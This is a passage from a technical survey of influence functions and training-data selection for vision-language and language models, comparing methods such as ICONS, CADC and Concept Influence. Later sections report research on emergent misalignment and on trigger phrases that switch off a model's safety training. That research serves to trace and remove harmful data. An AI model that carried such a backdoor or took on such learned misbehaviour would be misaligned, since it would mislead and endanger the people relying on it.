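| GQA | Objects and their relations | 63.0 | 58.9 | 60.7 |
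| VizWiz | Photographs taken by blind people | 47.8 | 44.3 | 50.1 |
| ScienceQA | Science questions with images | 68.4 | 68.5 | 70.8 |
| TextVQA | Text in images | 58.2 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| POPE | Whether an object is in the picture | 86.4 | 84.7 | 87.5 |
| MME | Yes-or-no questions | 1,476.9 | 1,483.0 | 1,485.7 |
| MMBench | Multiple choice, English | 66.1 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| MMBench | Multiple choice, Chinese | 58.9 | 54.8 | 55.8 |
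| LLaVA-Bench | Open-ended answers | 67.9 | 65.0 | 66.1 |
| Rel. | | 100 | 95.8 | 98.6 |

ICONS beat random selection on every benchmark, but often by about a point or less. VizWiz alone accounts for 1.2 points of ICONS's 2.8-point lead in Rel. Compared with the whole pool, the ICONS subset did better on four benchmarks and worse on six. The strongest competitor, with a Rel. of 97.4 per cent, was COINCIDE, which groups examples by a small model's internal activations and needs no target data. The other seven selection methods all did worse than random.

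When ICONS selected 60 per cent of the pool, the model trained on that subset reached 102.1 per cent of full-data performance on these ten benchmarks, so it did slightly better without the other 40 per cent.

ICONS scored the data using validation examples from the same ten benchmarks. This steers the selection towards the subjects and answer formats on which the model is later tested, although it is different from training on the test questions. Random selection and COINCIDE did not use these examples. The 98.6 per cent is therefore a result for targeted selection and does not show how well the subset would serve a developer who doesn't know in advance what users will ask. Naharas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) make this objection to both LESS and ICONS in *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Vision Language Models via Cross Modal Alignment Trajectories*, noting that suitable validation data is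 often unavailable for general-purpose models.

Wu and colleagues partly answered this question by testing the subset on eight benchmarks that played no role in the selection. Its advantage over random selection was larger there than on the ten target benchmarks. The project page gives a Rel. of 98.7 per cent for ICONS and 91.6 for random selection, but the individual ratios it lists for ICONS range from 95.5 to 114.0 and average 101.6. On ChartQA, the model trained on the ICONS subset scored 17.1, close to the 17.5 from training on the whole pool, although none of the target benchmarks is about charts. The highest ratio comes from CMMMU, a set of Chinese exam questions. The model trained on the ICONS subset scored 25.2 there, compared with 22.1 for the whole pool, but luck could have a large effect on scores this low.

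The subset also transferred to a larger model. LLaVA-1.5-13B reached 97.3 per cent with data selected by the 7-billion-parameter version, 98.1 with data it selected itself and 95.7 with random data. All of these models belong to the LLaVA-1.5 family. In an outside test on a newer 7-billion-parameter model, *CLIVO* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that ICONS beat random selection by only 0.66 points.

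### How much warm-up is enough

Influence scores depend on the model that supplies the gradients, and a longer warm-up improved the results for LESS. With no warm-up, the average over three benchmarks was 46.2, about the same as random selection. A warm-up on 5 per cent of the pool raised it to 49.3, on 25 per cent to 49.9, and on the whole pool to 50.5. Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern for their method at smaller warm-up sizes. With a 0.5 per cent warm-up it did worse than random selection, and going from 5 to 10 per cent still added 0.6 points.

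Wu and colleagues found the opposite for ICONS, where a full warm-up produced a worse subset than a 5 per cent one. For TIVE, warm-up size made no clear difference between 2 and 32 per cent. Part of the reason for the ICONS result may be that a model already trained on the whole pool has small, noisy gradients on much of it, and normalising the gradients hides how small they are. This cannot be the full explanation, because the same should apply to LESS. LESS may avoid the problem because it also adds up scores from four checkpoints, including early ones. With only one checkpoint, its average fell from 49.3 to 47.8.

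The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems, because a full warm-up means training on the entire pool, which the developer was trying to avoid.

### Benchmarks that favour different data

The ten sets of scores also show which benchmarks benefit from the same training examples. Wu and colleagues compared the top-scored examples for each pair of benchmarks and found these overlaps:

| Pair | Overlap (per cent) |
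|---|---|
| MMBench in English and in Chinese | 67.4 |
| POPE and GQA | 60.2 |
| VQAv2 and VizWiz | 49.0 |
| MMBench and GQA | 3.3 |

If each list is a fifth of the pool, two random lists would share 20 per cent of their examples, or 11 per cent if the overlap is measured as a share of both lists combined. The 60.2 per cent overlap for POPE and GQA is far above either figure, which makes sense because both benchmarks consist of short questions about objects in photographs. The 3.3 per cent for MMBench and GQA is far below both, so examples that score highly for one tend to score badly for the other.

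Answer format might explain part of this conflict. MMBench is multiple choice, while GQA expects a word or short phrase, and a gradient reflects the form of an answer as well as its content. An example that trains the model to reply with a single letter could therefore score well for MMBench and poorly for GQA, regardless of what its image shows. The overlap figures alone cannot show how much of the conflict comes from format, but scoring the same questions in both formats would.

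Because of conflicts like this, a shared subset has to leave out much of the data that would be selected for individual benchmarks. The final ICONS subset overlapped by only 3.27 per cent with the subset selected for VQAv2 alone, and by 24.21 per cent with the one for LLaVA-Bench, the highest of the ten. Yet its scores were on average only 1.33 per cent lower than those of subsets selected for each benchmark separately, and slightly higher on ScienceQA and POPE. Very different subsets can evidently train models that perform similarly, which is convenient for data selection but makes it hard to argue that any particular example was essential.

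### What is specific to images

The voting procedure does not depend on images, and the scoring formula is the same as for text. Images affect the scores through the gradients, which exclude the image encoder, since it stays fixed during instruction tuning. TIVE uses only the gradients of the LoRA matrices in the language model. Influence scores can therefore identify examples that change how the model uses the encoder's output, but not images that would have improved the encoder, for instance by teaching it to detect small print it currently misses.

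Naharas and colleagues see another problem with comparing examples by their gradients. Image and text vectors lie in different regions of the model's internal space, and the researchers argue that the part of the gradient that brings the two together overwhelms the parts specific to the image or the text. Two examples could then look similar because both teach the model to connect pictures with words, even if they have little else in common. The researchers instead compare how strongly each example's text tokens attend to its image tokens during training. They prove that similar attention implies similar gradients, but only for a transformer with one layer and one attention head.

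A model can also answer many visual instructions without using the image, for example by guessing that grass is green. Such examples may still get high influence scores, because the text alone can produce a useful gradient. To detect them, Wu and colleagues tried a visual dependency score, which compares the gradient an example produces with its real image to the one it produces with random noise instead. If the two gradients are nearly the same, the image contributes little. Selecting data with this score gave mixed results.

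One likely difficulty is that a difference between two gradients shows that the image matters, but not whether it makes the answer easier or harder to predict. Later methods compare losses, which do show the direction. *VisNec*, by Dong, Cai and colleagues (2026), scores each example as

ℓ(answer | question) − ℓ(answer | question, image)

For the first term, the model gets the same input with the image tokens masked. One of the paper's examples asks for descriptions of regions given only by their coordinates, which is impossible without the image, and it scores 3.47. A set of questions about a cow, which can mostly be answered from general knowledge, scores 0.21. A third example scores −1.21 because its labels are wrong. Its answer to "Is it outdoors?" is yes, but the image shows a furnished room, so the model predicts the wrong label better when it cannot see the image.

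Some kinds of question depend on the image more than others, so ranking the whole pool by this score would fill the subset with examples from a few tasks. Dong and colleagues instead group the questions into 20 clusters, discard every example with a score of zero or less, and keep the highest-scoring ones in each cluster. With 15 per cent of LLaVA-665K, they report a Rel. of 100.2 per cent over ten benchmarks. The method needs two forward passes per example, no gradients and no validation data. However, it does not estimate influence, because a high score means only that the image helps predict the answer, and the model may already have learned all it can from the example.

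Researchers have not agreed on how best to remove the image. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) blurs it heavily instead of masking it. Either way, the input is unlike anything in the model's training data, which may raise the loss for reasons unrelated to the question. Dong and colleagues argue that this bias cancels out when they rank examples within a cluster, but that is true only if the bias is about equal for all examples in the cluster.

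Filtering by visual need, as stated, would remove all 40,000 ShareGPT conversations in LLaVA-665K. These conversations have no images, so their loss is the same with and without visual input, and they score zero. If they helped LLaVA-1.5 with questions in Chinese, as its developers believe, the filter would discard useful data.

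## Attributing training data to capabilities instead of single tasks

A query rarely isolates one skill. A question about a bar chart tests chart reading, but the model's loss on it also depends on the question's wording, the chart's topic and the answer's format. A training example can lower that loss by matching any of these. Averaging over a whole benchmark, as ICONS does, cancels some of the incidental features but keeps those that all the questions share, such as multiple-choice answers.

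Sindlinger and colleagues examined this problem in text-only models. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contain a given grammatical construction, to confirm that the model learned the rule from those sentences. They then checked whether influence scores ranked the same sentences highly. For reflexive pronouns, scoring a correct sentence was not enough. The researchers also had to subtract the influence on a wrong sentence that differs only in the pronoun:

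I(z, "The boy hurt himself") − I(z, "The boy hurt herself")

Suppose a training sentence about a boy's injury has an influence score of 5 on the correct sentence and 4.9 on the wrong one, while a training sentence about a man who taught himself Greek scores 2 and 0.5. Ranking by the score on the correct sentence alone puts the injury sentence first. Subtracting the score on the wrong sentence leaves 0.1 and 1.5, which puts the sentence with the reflexive pronoun first.

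Words like "anymore", which normally need a negation, also required the contrast. For two other constructions and for facts, the correct sentence alone gave a similar ranking. But a contrast does not guarantee good results. With the largest model, at most 30 per cent of the top ten sentences for reflexives contained the construction, while a plain word search using the same contrast found it every time. For facts such as the capital of France, 66 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19 per cent mentioned both.

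Another option is to build the query from many examples of the same skill. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses a set of sentence pairs as the query for each grammatical rule, then selects the 60,000 most influential sentences that don't contain the construction itself. Sindlinger and colleagues report that removing such sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, so a broad query can find data that teaches a skill indirectly.

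### CADC, step by step

Capability-Attributed Data Curation (CADC), a 2025 method for vision-language models, uses clusters of related tasks as queries. The tasks come from *MMT-Bench* (Ying, Meng and colleagues, 2024), which has 31,325 multiple-choice questions in 162 subtasks, from recognising animals to shopping on a website. CADC uses only the validation questions, of which LMMs-Lab's *MMT-Benchmark* lists 3,130, or about 19 per subtask.

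1. Save four checkpoints of SmolVLM-256M, a vision-language model with 256 million parameters. At each checkpoint, compute the AdamW update for every validation question, using LoRA and random projection to keep it short.
2. Average the updates within each subtask and add them up over the checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate. This gives one vector per subtask.
3. Link two subtasks if the cosine similarity of their vectors is above 0.2.
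4. Run the Leiden algorithm, which divides a network into groups with many links inside them and few between them. CADC treats each group as a capability.
5. Score every training example against every capability by the average cosine similarity between its updates and those of the capability's questions, again summed over the checkpoints. Put the example in the pool of its best capability, and in any other pool where its score is within a small tolerance of the best.
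6. Give each pool a share of the budget proportional to its average self-influence, and keep its highest-scoring examples.
7. Train on one pool after another, mixing in some data from earlier stages.

Suppose an example scores 0.31, 0.29 and 0.10 on three capabilities. A tolerance of 0.05 puts it in the first two pools, while CADC's default of 0.01 puts it only in the first. If the pools have average self-influences of 2, 3 and 5, a budget of 10,000 examples splits into 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000.

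Like TIVE, CADC uses self-influence to measure difficulty, but it sums self-influence over the four checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate. CADC also uses the trend in self-influence to order the training. It treats a rise as a sign that the model needs more data for a capability, and a fall as a sign that the model has learned most of what it can from the data. Averaging self-influence over a pool does not remove the distortion caused by wrong labels and short answers.

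### Three clusters and their names

The algorithm found three clusters. It does not name them, so the labels are the developers' interpretation of what the members have in common. Some members fit better than others:

| Cluster | Subtasks | Members that fit the name | Members that fit less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural grounding | 58 | Object detection, scene graphs | Writing a poem about an image, understanding memes |
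| Perceptual recognition | 75 | Recognising animals, food and landmarks | Raven's Progressive Matrices, counting by reasoning |
| Symbolic reasoning | 29 | Questions about charts, turning equations into code | Colour illusions, reading handwriting |

Raven's Progressive Matrices are classified under perception, although they are a classic test of abstract reasoning. Converting a chart to text counts as structural grounding, but converting it to a table counts as symbolic reasoning.

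MMT-Bench has a single category for hallucination, but CADC puts hallucinated objects under perception and hallucinated relations under symbolic reasoning. CADC's developers see such departures from everyday categories as evidence that its clusters reflect how the model actually learns. The hallucination split is plausible, but with about 19 questions per subtask, some of the odd placements could equally be noise.

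The three pools of training data are less distinct than their names suggest. Together they contain 33,266 unique examples, or 5 per cent of LLaVA-665K. Of these, 8,632 are in both the structural and the symbolic pool, more than 60 per cent of each.

### Results on small and large models

SmolVLM-256M reached a Rel. of 107.1 per cent when trained on the 5 per cent of LLaVA-665K that CADC selected. With the same amount of data, random selection reached 96.4 per cent, TIVE 96.5, LESS 91.5 and ICONS 89.2.

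These percentages come from low scores. The CADC model scored 25.5 and 25.7 on two versions of MMT-Bench, where guessing among four options would give 25. On HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and hallucinations, the CADC model scored 24.1 and the TIVE model scored 18.1. This six-point difference is a third of TIVE's score, so it has a large effect on Rel.

Larger SmolVLM models did not match full-data training with 5 per cent of the data:

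| Model | Random 5% | 5% selected by SmolVLM-256M | 5% selected by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 96.4 | 107.1 | 107.1 |
| SmolVLM-500M | 65.1 | 91.3 | 96.0 |
| SmolVLM-2.2B | 84.1 | 95.4 | 89.0 |

The lead over random selection is still large for all three. On Vision-Flan, another instruction dataset, the lead was only four to five points, and CADC reached 72 to 88 per cent of full-data performance.

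When CADC used SmolVLM-256M to select training data for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model averaged 102.2 per cent of its full-data performance with 5 per cent of the pool and 104.7 per cent with 15 per cent. TIVE reached 101.0 per cent with 15 per cent of the pool. CADC's lead at 5 per cent depends on the Chinese version of MMBench, where it scored 108.5 per cent of the full-data result. Without that test, CADC averages 101.0 per cent and TIVE 101.2, although CADC used a third as much data.

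The answer format may have helped CADC, since all the questions that guide its selection are multiple choice, and so are five of the six tests in this comparison. On a second set of tests, CADC reached 101.2 per cent with 5 per cent of the data, compared with 98.1 per cent for ICONS with 20 per cent. The individual ICONS results match those in Wu and colleagues' ICONS paper, so they were probably taken from it rather than from a new run under the same conditions.

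CADC needs about 2.7 million training gradients for LLaVA-665K, one per example at each of four checkpoints. But each gradient takes far less computation with SmolVLM-256M than with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has about 27 times as many parameters. CADC's developers also argue that LLaVA is a poor model for selecting data because its first training stage used only 558,000 examples, fewer than its instruction tuning did.

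### Whether the clusters are real capabilities

The most direct test in the CADC experiments replaces the discovered clusters with task labels made by people and keeps everything else. The reported Rel. falls from 107.1 to 93.2 per cent, the largest drop from removing any component. The individual scores contradict this figure:

| Test | Full CADC | Human task labels | Equal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
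| RealWorldQA | 42.7 | 45.8 | 38.2 |
| HallusionBench | 24.1 | 20.8 | 18.9 |
| ScienceQA | 35.5 | 35.4 | 34.5 |
| TextVQA | 33.5 | 32.6 | 31.9 |
| DocVQA | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 |
| MMT-Bench, images merged | 25.5 | 24.6 | 23.1 |
| MMT-Bench, images separate | 25.7 | 25.0 | 22.6 |
| Reported Rel. | 107.1 | 93.2 | 104.0 |

The version with human labels scored higher than the one with equal budgets on every test, so it cannot have a lower Rel. At least one of the averages must be wrong. If someone swapped the two by accident, the discovered clusters would add 3.1 points instead of 13.9. Judging by the individual scores, the clusters helped noticeably on HallusionBench, hurt on RealWorldQA and changed the other scores by less than a point.

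The equal-budget result also suggests a lot of noise. CADC's own budget shares were 32, 35 and 33 per cent, so equal shares should select almost the same data. Yet the equal-share version and the original differ by 4.5 points on RealWorldQA and 5.2 on HallusionBench.

Results also varied widely with the order of training. Structural, then perceptual, then symbolic data gave the best result, 107.1 per cent. The two orders that began with perceptual data gave 92.6 and 93.9 per cent, less than training on a random 5 per cent of the data. With only one run per order, it is hard to tell how much of this variation is due to the curriculum.

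The number of clusters depends on the similarity threshold. Suppose tasks A and B have a similarity of 0.35, B and C 0.25, and A and C 0.05. A threshold of 0.2 puts all three in one cluster because B links A and C, while a threshold of 0.3 leaves C on its own. CADC uses a threshold of 0.2, which corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees, so it can link subtasks whose update directions are nearly perpendicular. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space would usually be even closer to 90 degrees, though.

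Ying and colleagues had already clustered the same 162 subtasks in a similar way and got 12 clusters. They fine-tuned another model, QwenVL-Chat, on each subtask separately and compared the directions in which its weights moved. The different model and clustering algorithm may explain part of the disagreement, but these tasks clearly don't always form three clusters. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a text-only model, discloses the choices behind its clusters. Its developers grouped benchmarks that rank 70 models similarly, set the threshold by hand and then moved some tasks so that each cluster had a single format.

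The clusters also depend on the benchmark, because CADC cannot discover a capability that MMT-Bench's subtasks don't test. The MMT-Bench team created these subtasks by brainstorming broad task categories and then dividing them.

The underlying idea that similar updates indicate shared skills has better evidence. Ying and colleagues ranked 30 models on each subtask and measured how well the rankings agreed between subtasks. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.29 over all pairs of subtasks and 0.60 for the closest pairs on their map. *MMIU* (2024) applied the same technique to 52 multi-image tasks and found that related tasks, such as two about using graphical interfaces, ended up close together. These results support grouping tasks by their updates, but they don't specifically support CADC's three groups, which no independent team appears to have replicated.

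CADC reports that each pool mainly influences its own cluster, and that self-influence changes differently over time in each pool. The first result follows from the method, because the same update directions define the clusters and assign the training examples to them. The second would probably hold for any three pools with different kinds of data. A stronger test would be to train on one pool and check whether its own subtasks improve more than the others. CADC does include single-pool training runs, with Rel. values of 90.2 per cent for structural, 75.4 for perceptual and 92.9 for symbolic data, but these averages do not show which skills improved.

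MMT-Bench also supplies two of the seven scores in the SmolVLM evaluation. If those scores include validation questions, CADC selected data for some of the questions it was tested on. Such overlap probably doesn't explain CADC's lead over TIVE, which is largest on RealWorldQA and HallusionBench.

### Concept Influence: a direction as the query

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) broadens the query in a different way. It uses a direction in the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing a text. Researchers have found directions that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. A simple way to find one is to average a layer's activations over responses that show the trait, then subtract the average over responses that don't.

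If v is the direction and a(x; θ) the activations on a text x, the inner product v · a(x; θ) measures how strongly the trait is present. Concept Influence uses this number in place of the query's loss. Its score for a training example z is

−∇(v · a(x; θ))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

A positive score means that training on z strengthens the trait. (The paper's formula omits the minus sign.) The method still needs a test text x, so Kowal and colleagues use the fine-tuned model's responses that show the trait most clearly. The direction determines which aspect of the response counts toward the score.

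One test response gave violent advice about revenge and mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by topic with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into interpretable features. Ordinary influence functions ranked topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food highest. With Concept Influence, the top topics included slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and came mostly from the harmful half of the training data.

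### Tests on unintended behaviour

The main experiments study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad data from a narrow domain makes a model behave badly in general. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two text-only models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four datasets: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained, and had another language model rate the retrained models for "evil" and sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 100.

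Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the unwanted trait. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full dataset. On insecure code, the full dataset gave a score of about 1, and a selected subset gave about ten times that.

Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. For sycophancy in Qwen, though, a simpler method called Projection Difference did better than Concept Influence on opinions and medical advice.

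### Faster versions and their limits

Concept Influence is no faster than an influence function, since it uses the same gradients and inverse Hessian. The large speed-up comes from two approximations that only use activations. Projection Difference compares the activations on the training answer y with those on the model's own answer y′ to the same prompt p:

v · [a(p, y) − a(p, y′)]

Kowal and colleagues derive it by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, ignoring how the parameters affect the activations, and treating the remaining gradient as the difference between the two answers. Vector Filter also drops the model's own answer, leaving v · a(p, y).

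For example, suppose one training answer scores 2.0 on the trait and the model's own answer to the same prompt scores 1.8, while a second training answer scores 1.5 and the model's own answer scores 0.3. Vector Filter ranks the first example higher (2.0 versus 1.5). Projection Difference ranks the second higher (1.2 versus 0.2), because the model already answers the first prompt similarly and has little to learn from that example.

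The times for 1,000 training examples were as follows, not counting the inverse Hessian that the two slower methods need.

| Method | Seconds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 | – |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1.0 |
| Projection Difference | 142 | 8.2 |
| Vector Filter | 57 | 20.4 |

Both approximations worked well when the harmful data resembled the behaviour being tested, as with extreme opinions and "evil", but were much less reliable otherwise. On the maths dataset, Vector Filter sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples. Wrong calculations do not look evil, even if training on many of them makes the model behave worse elsewhere. Concept Influence was more reliable there, probably because it estimates what training on an example does to the model instead of measuring what the example looks like.

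On ordinary data, the fast methods may be enough. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a collection of human-written conversations of which about 2 to 3 per cent are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's score on MTBench, a test of following instructions in conversation, from 38 to 67, but raised its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 per cent that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same MTBench score and a lower "evil" score of 0.8. Using less data may explain part of this reduction, since the "evil" score generally rose with the amount of training.

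## Whether influence scores predict what retraining does

An influence score is a prediction about retraining, and it can fail in several ways. Random differences between training runs may hide the effect being measured. The score may reflect a feature of the query that has little to do with the behaviour of interest. Scores for single examples may not add up to the effect of removing many at once, and removing data may do little to change a model. Most research on these problems uses text-only models.

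### Noise from the training run

Seed noise can easily hide the effect of a single example. Suppose a query's loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing one example raises the average loss by 0.001. A researcher would need 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it for that difference to be twice its standard error. If the researcher instead removed many examples one at a time, retraining once for each, and their true effects differed by about 0.001, even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.02 with the measured changes.

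Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that influence functions can do badly in leave-one-out tests even when they work. They treat a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models determined by the training data. An attribution method should predict how this distribution changes when an example is missing, but it need not predict the result of a particular run.

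The simplest way to compare two distributions is by their means, as the LDS does by averaging over seeds. But a training example can matter without changing the mean. Suppose three runs with an example give outputs of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, and three runs without it give 1, 3 and 5. The mean is 3 in both cases, but the output depends much more on the seed without the example. The 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other, is about 1.55.

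In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one data point whose removal shifted the average prediction most, and another whose removal shifted it only modestly but made the predictions much more variable. With a small network trained on handwritten digits, they used influence functions to find images whose removal should make the outputs less variable, and the outputs did become less variable when they retrained without those images. A developer could use this method to make training more repeatable.

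### A derivation without a single minimum

The same paper gives influence functions a better theoretical basis. The usual derivation assumes that the loss has one minimum and that training finds it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues start from unrolling instead. If rₜ is the estimated shift in the parameters at step t from leaving out z, then

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) rₜ + (η/b) ∇ℓ(z; θₜ)

where b is the batch size and the last term appears only when z is in the batch. Each step shrinks the existing shift in directions where the loss curves upwards, and each appearance of z adds to it. In a dataset of n examples, the two effects balance when Hr = ∇ℓ(z)/n. Solving for r gives H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)/n, which is the influence function's estimate.

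If the run settles at a local minimum and the learning rate falls in a suitable way, the shift provably converges to this value, apart from possible movement in directions where the loss is completely flat. The proof needs further technical conditions, but it allows the loss to have many minima and different runs to end at different ones. Adding the estimated shift to each of several trained models then gives an approximate sample of retrained models. For a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the unrolled estimates and influence functions reached about 90 per cent late in training, and the flat directions hardly affected the predictions.

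This only partly supports influence functions. The theorem shows that two derivatives agree, so it does not cover the error from using a derivative to estimate the effect of removing data completely. It also applies to long training runs, not a single pass like LLaVA-1.5's. Large models require damping, which moves the estimate further from retraining and closer to the proximal Bregman response. None of the experiments used a language or multimodal model.

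### Whether high scores find the expected data

Many evaluations avoid retraining by choosing a behaviour whose source seems obvious and checking whether that source gets high scores. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this with two text-only models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, fine-tuned with LoRA. In one task, they mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones and used the fine-tuned model's harmful responses as queries. Other tasks involved emotions, types of arithmetic, and hidden trigger phrases that switch off a model's safety training.

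The paper compares three gradient methods with RepSim, which looks for training examples that produce similar internal activations. Two of the gradient methods, DataInf and LiSSA, approximate the inverse Hessian, and the third leaves it out. The next table shows the percentage of cases in which each method's top choice for Llama-2-7B was of the expected kind.

| Expected match | Gradient product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
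|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful example, 20 of 40 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful example, 20 of 250 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Same emotion, five kinds | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Same type of arithmetic, ten kinds | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Same trigger phrase, five phrases | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

Of the 250 examples, 20 were harmful, so a random choice would be right 8 per cent of the time. Two of the methods did far worse than that, which suggests a systematic bias. One possible cause is that a few harmless examples have very large gradients and rank first for almost every query.

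One of the three explanations Li and colleagues offer is that damping makes the inverse Hessian close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the curvature correction has almost no effect. The near-identical results with and without LiSSA support this, at least for their settings. Another explanation is that gradients become unstable as fine-tuning converges, which would also affect any method based on a single late checkpoint.

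Their third explanation is that changes in parameters do not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on harmless examples moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13 and barely changed how often it complied with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved them the same distance and raised compliance by 91 percentage points. This difference is not evidence against the influence formula, because an influence score depends on the direction of the shift as well as its length. For example, if the query's gradient is (1, 0), a shift of (0.13, 0) changes the query's loss and a shift of (0, 0.13) does not.

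The main tests also assume that the expected examples are the influential ones. The researchers did retrain models on the examples each method selected. RepSim's selections gave better results for emotions and for a set of grammar exercises, while all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic. This is evidence about which examples make good training sets, but it does not measure the effect of leaving any of them out.

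### Models trained with and without a phenomenon

Sindlinger and colleagues trained text-only models with and without a grammatical construction, on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, which allows a stricter test. They kept only the queries that the model trained with the construction answered correctly and the model trained without it got wrong. Removing sentences with correctly used words such as "anymore" from the training data lowered the largest model's accuracy on such words from 86 to 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

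The researchers then tested plain gradient similarity, K-FAC and TrackStar by counting how many of each method's ten highest-scored sentences contained the construction. For the largest model, up to 86 per cent of the best method's top ten contained the construction for sentences such as "There are few cars". The figure was at most 51 per cent for words like "anymore" and for a rule about word order in questions, and reflexive pronouns were the hardest. K-FAC did best on all four constructions, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

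BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, matched the best influence method on questions and did worse on two other constructions. It beat the influence methods only on reflexives, which are easy to find by keyword because they always contain one of a few words. The influence methods found reflexives more reliably in models trained on less data. In the larger models, many of the other top-ranked sentences had related structures, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". These sentences could be useful evidence for the rule even though they count as errors in the test.

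Facts were harder to trace. Of 7,731 facts in the benchmark, only 601 had at least ten sentences in the main corpus that mentioned both entities, such as Paris and France. The largest model knew 18.8 per cent of these. For each fact it knew, the researchers removed those sentences, along with sentences that mentioned just one of the two entities, unless that entity was too common. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points. Removal sometimes helped with a different fact. Once "Warsaw" was missing from the data, it was no longer an alternative to "Prague" as the model's answer for the capital of the Czech Republic.

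For the facts that the model did lose, at most 35 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities, or 26 per cent for a model trained on Wikipedia. About a fifth of the Wikipedia model's top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame gradient normalisation, which corrects one length bias but can create another by giving a single name more weight when the sentence is very short. The study used one seed per model, so chance may account for some of the differences between methods.

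### Influential text and text that states a fact

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduced TrackStar and compared it with BM25 keyword search on a larger scale, using text-only models with up to 8 billion parameters trained on two passes through 160 billion tokens of web text. Over many facts, TrackStar was better than BM25 at finding passages that affect the model's prediction, but worse at finding passages that state the answer. For the query "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of", though, TrackStar's top result does give his birthplace as Paris.

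These results are compatible because the passages that state a fact need not be the ones that most influence the model's answer. A passage that states a fact may add little if the model has already learned it elsewhere, and a passage about Paris that never mentions the painter can make "Paris" a more likely answer. In the earlier mT5 experiment, removing the passages that TRAK selected likewise reduced accuracy far more than removing the passages that stated the fact. Keyword search may be better for finding a source to cite without being better for explaining the model's answers.

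In apparent contrast, Sindlinger and colleagues found that BM25 keyword search did worse than influence methods on facts. This is probably because they compared correct statements with wrong ones, such as "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany". The shared word "Paris" cancels out, so any sentence about France scores well. BM25 improved substantially when they used the correct statement alone.

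*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* provides the clearest retraining evidence that influential text can differ from the obvious text. The researchers used five models with 67 million parameters each and different starting parameters, trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each model and each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon, then retrained with the same starting parameters and data order. They compared the results with those from removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

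In all 75 comparisons, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more. Averaged over the five models, the extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less, as did removing 60,000 random sentences that contained the phenomenon, in the five cases where there were enough of them. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, and on other phenomena by a median of 0.3.

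The researchers tested accuracy on sentence pairs that they had not used for scoring, so the result is stronger evidence than a match between scores and expectations. However, it applies to a large group of 60,000 sentences, or 2.5 per cent of the corpus, and their joint effect does not show that the scores of individual sentences are right. The largest effects were also mostly on phenomena that the original models had not learned well, including one on which they were right only 31 per cent of the time.

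### Examples that overlap

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, use a second-order term to correct part of the error that comes from adding up individual scores. If uᵢ = H⁻¹∇ℓ(zᵢ), then removing example i from n shifts the parameters by about uᵢ/n. Their estimate for removing a group is

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇ℓ(z′)ᵀuᵢ + (1/2n²) Σᵢⱼ uᵢᵀ H′ uⱼ

where H′ is the Hessian of the query's loss. The first sum adds the ordinary influence scores. The second covers every pair in the group, and each example's interaction with itself. It is large when the examples push the parameters in similar directions.

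Suppose a model with one parameter, θ = 4, has a query loss of ½(θ − 3)², and removing either of two training examples would lower θ by 1. Removing one reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0. Removing both takes θ to 2, where the loss is 0.5 again. The ordinary formula predicts a change of −1 for each example and −2 for both. The extra term adds ½ × (−2)² = 2 to the prediction for both, giving the correct change of zero. The method still assumes that the parameter shifts add up, but the leverage problem in the earlier four-number example shows that they don't always.

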